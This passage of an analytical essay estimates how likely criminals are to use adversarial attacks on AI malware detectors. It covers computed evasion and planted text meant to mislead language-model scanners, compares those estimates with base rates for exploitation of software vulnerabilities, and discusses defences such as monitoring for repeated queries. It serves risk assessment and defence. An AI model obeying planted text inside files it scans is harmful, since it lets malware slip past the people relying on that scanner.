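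*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 271 practitioners about what outsiders could do with their systems. In 32.8 percent of cases, outsiders could both submit inputs and see the results, as the feedback condition requires. This is close to the 0.3 in the table. In only 4.1 percent could they also access the model itself. Eight of the published black-box attacks compared in the paper needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 percent of practitioners reported a limit in that range. Most systems that accepted queries allowed either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number.

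The survey covered AI in general, and only about one participant in seven worked in cybersecurity. The right number for a particular detector may be quite different, higher for an antivirus product attackers can buy and lower for a company's network detector.

Defenders can also cut off the attacker's feedback. Eykholt and colleagues attacked an image model while a second program watched for near-identical queries. The program caught 93 of 100 attacks on a model hardened with adversarial examples, even though the attacker knew the model's internals. It still caught 75 when the attacker sent 35 rounds of harmless queries between attempts. With longer gaps the attacker nearly always got through, but had to make many more queries and guess how far back the program's memory reached.

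Planted text scores high on the two conditions where computed evasion scores lowest. An attacker doesn't have to run out of easier methods before trying it, because pasting two lines takes almost no effort and works alongside packing, and the attacker needs no feedback. Planted text is also easier to recognize, because it has to be readable. The only lower score is 0.3, because many victims have no AI scanner for the text to mislead. The product of the five scores is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 17 percent.

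These numbers were written with hindsight, since Cisco Talos had already counted 84 malware samples with planted text. A fair test would be to write down numbers for a technique that no criminal has used yet. The 17 percent is also only the chance that somebody tries planted text and gets noticed. The harm from planted text depends mostly on how often a language model makes the final decision on a file.

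Multiplying the probabilities of many conditions pushes almost any forecast toward zero, and the forecast will be too low if the forecaster treats linked conditions as independent. The conditions here are linked, because an attacker whose easier methods have all failed has more reason to seek feedback.

For a spy who wants to stay hidden in one well-defended organization, plausible numbers for the first four conditions might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, which give a 29 percent chance that the spy uses a computed attack. If analysts would recognize such an attack one time in 20, the chance of a recorded case is only 1.5 percent. Raff and colleagues define a company's risk as the probability of an attack times its cost, so the 29 percent is the relevant figure for estimating risk. For the ordinary criminal in the table, the chance of use is only 1.4 percent, even before the recognition condition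 is applied.

### A comparison with software vulnerabilities

A forecaster can check such an estimate against years of data on how often attackers exploit published software vulnerabilities. Like an attack paper, a published vulnerability shows that something can be broken.

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, combined reports from four worldwide sensor networks. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors detected attempts to exploit 12,243 of the 192,035 published vulnerabilities, or 6.4 percent. Exploit code was public for 24,133 vulnerabilities. Even if every exploited vulnerability was among those, attackers were seen trying to exploit only about half of them.

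Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* also reports that about 6 percent of published vulnerabilities had been exploited, and that fewer than one in 20 of those were used against more than a tenth of organizations. Fewer than 0.3 percent of published vulnerabilities therefore became widespread threats. This smaller share is the fairer comparison for a forecast that an attack will become typical.

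Other counts are lower, partly because they cover shorter periods. CIO Dive reports that attackers exploited less than 1 percent of vulnerabilities over a year, although exploits existed for about 10,500 of them. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found that the ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell from 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026, mainly because the number of published flaws grew so much. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) predicts a further fall as researchers find more flaws that nobody exploits. The share of published attacks that criminals use may fall in a similar way, since the number of attack papers can grow much faster than the number of criminals.

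Pierazzi and colleagues counted about 40 papers on adversarial machine learning and malware, which allows a rough test of the 6.4 percent base rate and the 0.4 percent estimate. If each paper had a 6.4 percent chance of leading to a recorded attack, the expected number would be between two and three, and the chance of none would be about 7 percent. At 0.4 percent, the chance of none would be about 85 percent. Nobody has confirmed a case, which fits the lower figure better. However, the test treats the papers as independent, and some of them proposed no attack that a criminal could use.

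A lower rate makes sense because a software flaw can by itself let an attacker into a computer, which an adversarial example can't do. Sensors can also recognize most known exploits by their signatures, while a computed change to a file may look like any other change.

### The case for worst-case research

Most attack papers were not meant as forecasts. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to costs, but they accept that a paper may properly assume an attacker who knows everything. Cryptographers have long worked on the same principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defense that depends on secrecy can fail once someone examines it, as Cylance's did after two people bought a copy and looked inside.

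A worst-case test is most informative to a forecaster when the attack fails. If an attacker with full access to the model can't evade the detector, one who sees only its verdicts probably can't either. A successful attack shows only that the first of the five conditions holds. Tests with weaker attackers are closer to what a detector will face, and Apruzzese and colleagues praise researchers who publish them even when the attacks fail.

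Adversarial examples are also worth studying for reasons other than crime. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) treats many of the usual scenarios as questions of robustness, meaning how well a model copes with unusual inputs, rather than security. On that view, the scenarios are worth studying whether or not a criminal would attempt them. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) describes computed noise that people can add to their own photographs to make them harder for image generators to alter.

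Al-Maliki and colleagues are more critical of the security research, which began with isolated models and artificially limited attackers in the hope of working up to complete systems and realistic attackers. They wrote that after a decade of work it had achieved neither, and that adversarial attacks had posed no significant threat to complex systems outside the laboratory.

Companies can also prevent a predicted attack by acting on the warning, as Microsoft may have done, but too few acted on the warnings for this to explain the general lack of attacks.

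Garrity argues that AI tools give defenders a chance to fix flaws before attackers use them, and the vulnerability data allow a rough check. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for all flaws. The comparison is rough because many of these flaws are recent, so attackers may still exploit them, and because human researchers also often warn vendors before publishing.

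The remaining reply, that the forecasts were early rather than wrong, doesn't hold for a forecast that gave a date. McAfee's was for 2018, and it would still be wrong if criminals started computing adversarial examples in 2028. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop of experts from industry, universities and government, who gave no date. They knew that most attacks had happened in research settings, but expected them to become more frequent wherever beating a model brings money or a strategic advantage.

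The years without a confirmed case are evidence against some versions of this reply. If the chance of a confirmed case had been 30 percent a year, the probability of none in the nine years from 2018 to 2026 would have been about 4 percent. At 10 percent a year it would have been about 39 percent, so the record is compatible with a small yearly chance. Software flaws give some idea of the usual delay. Cyentia found that half of the flaws that attackers ever exploit are first attacked within about four and a half months. But 38 percent of exploitation attempts target flaws more than ten years old, so a method isn't safe to ignore just because it is old.

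The conditions can also change. Sophos found an attacker's laboratory that used AI agents to build and test malware, which makes feedback easier to get and automates more of the work. If better defenses and cheaper computing meant that the chance that no easier method would work rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and the chance of getting feedback doubled to 0.6, the estimate for computed evasion would rise tenfold, to about 4 percent.
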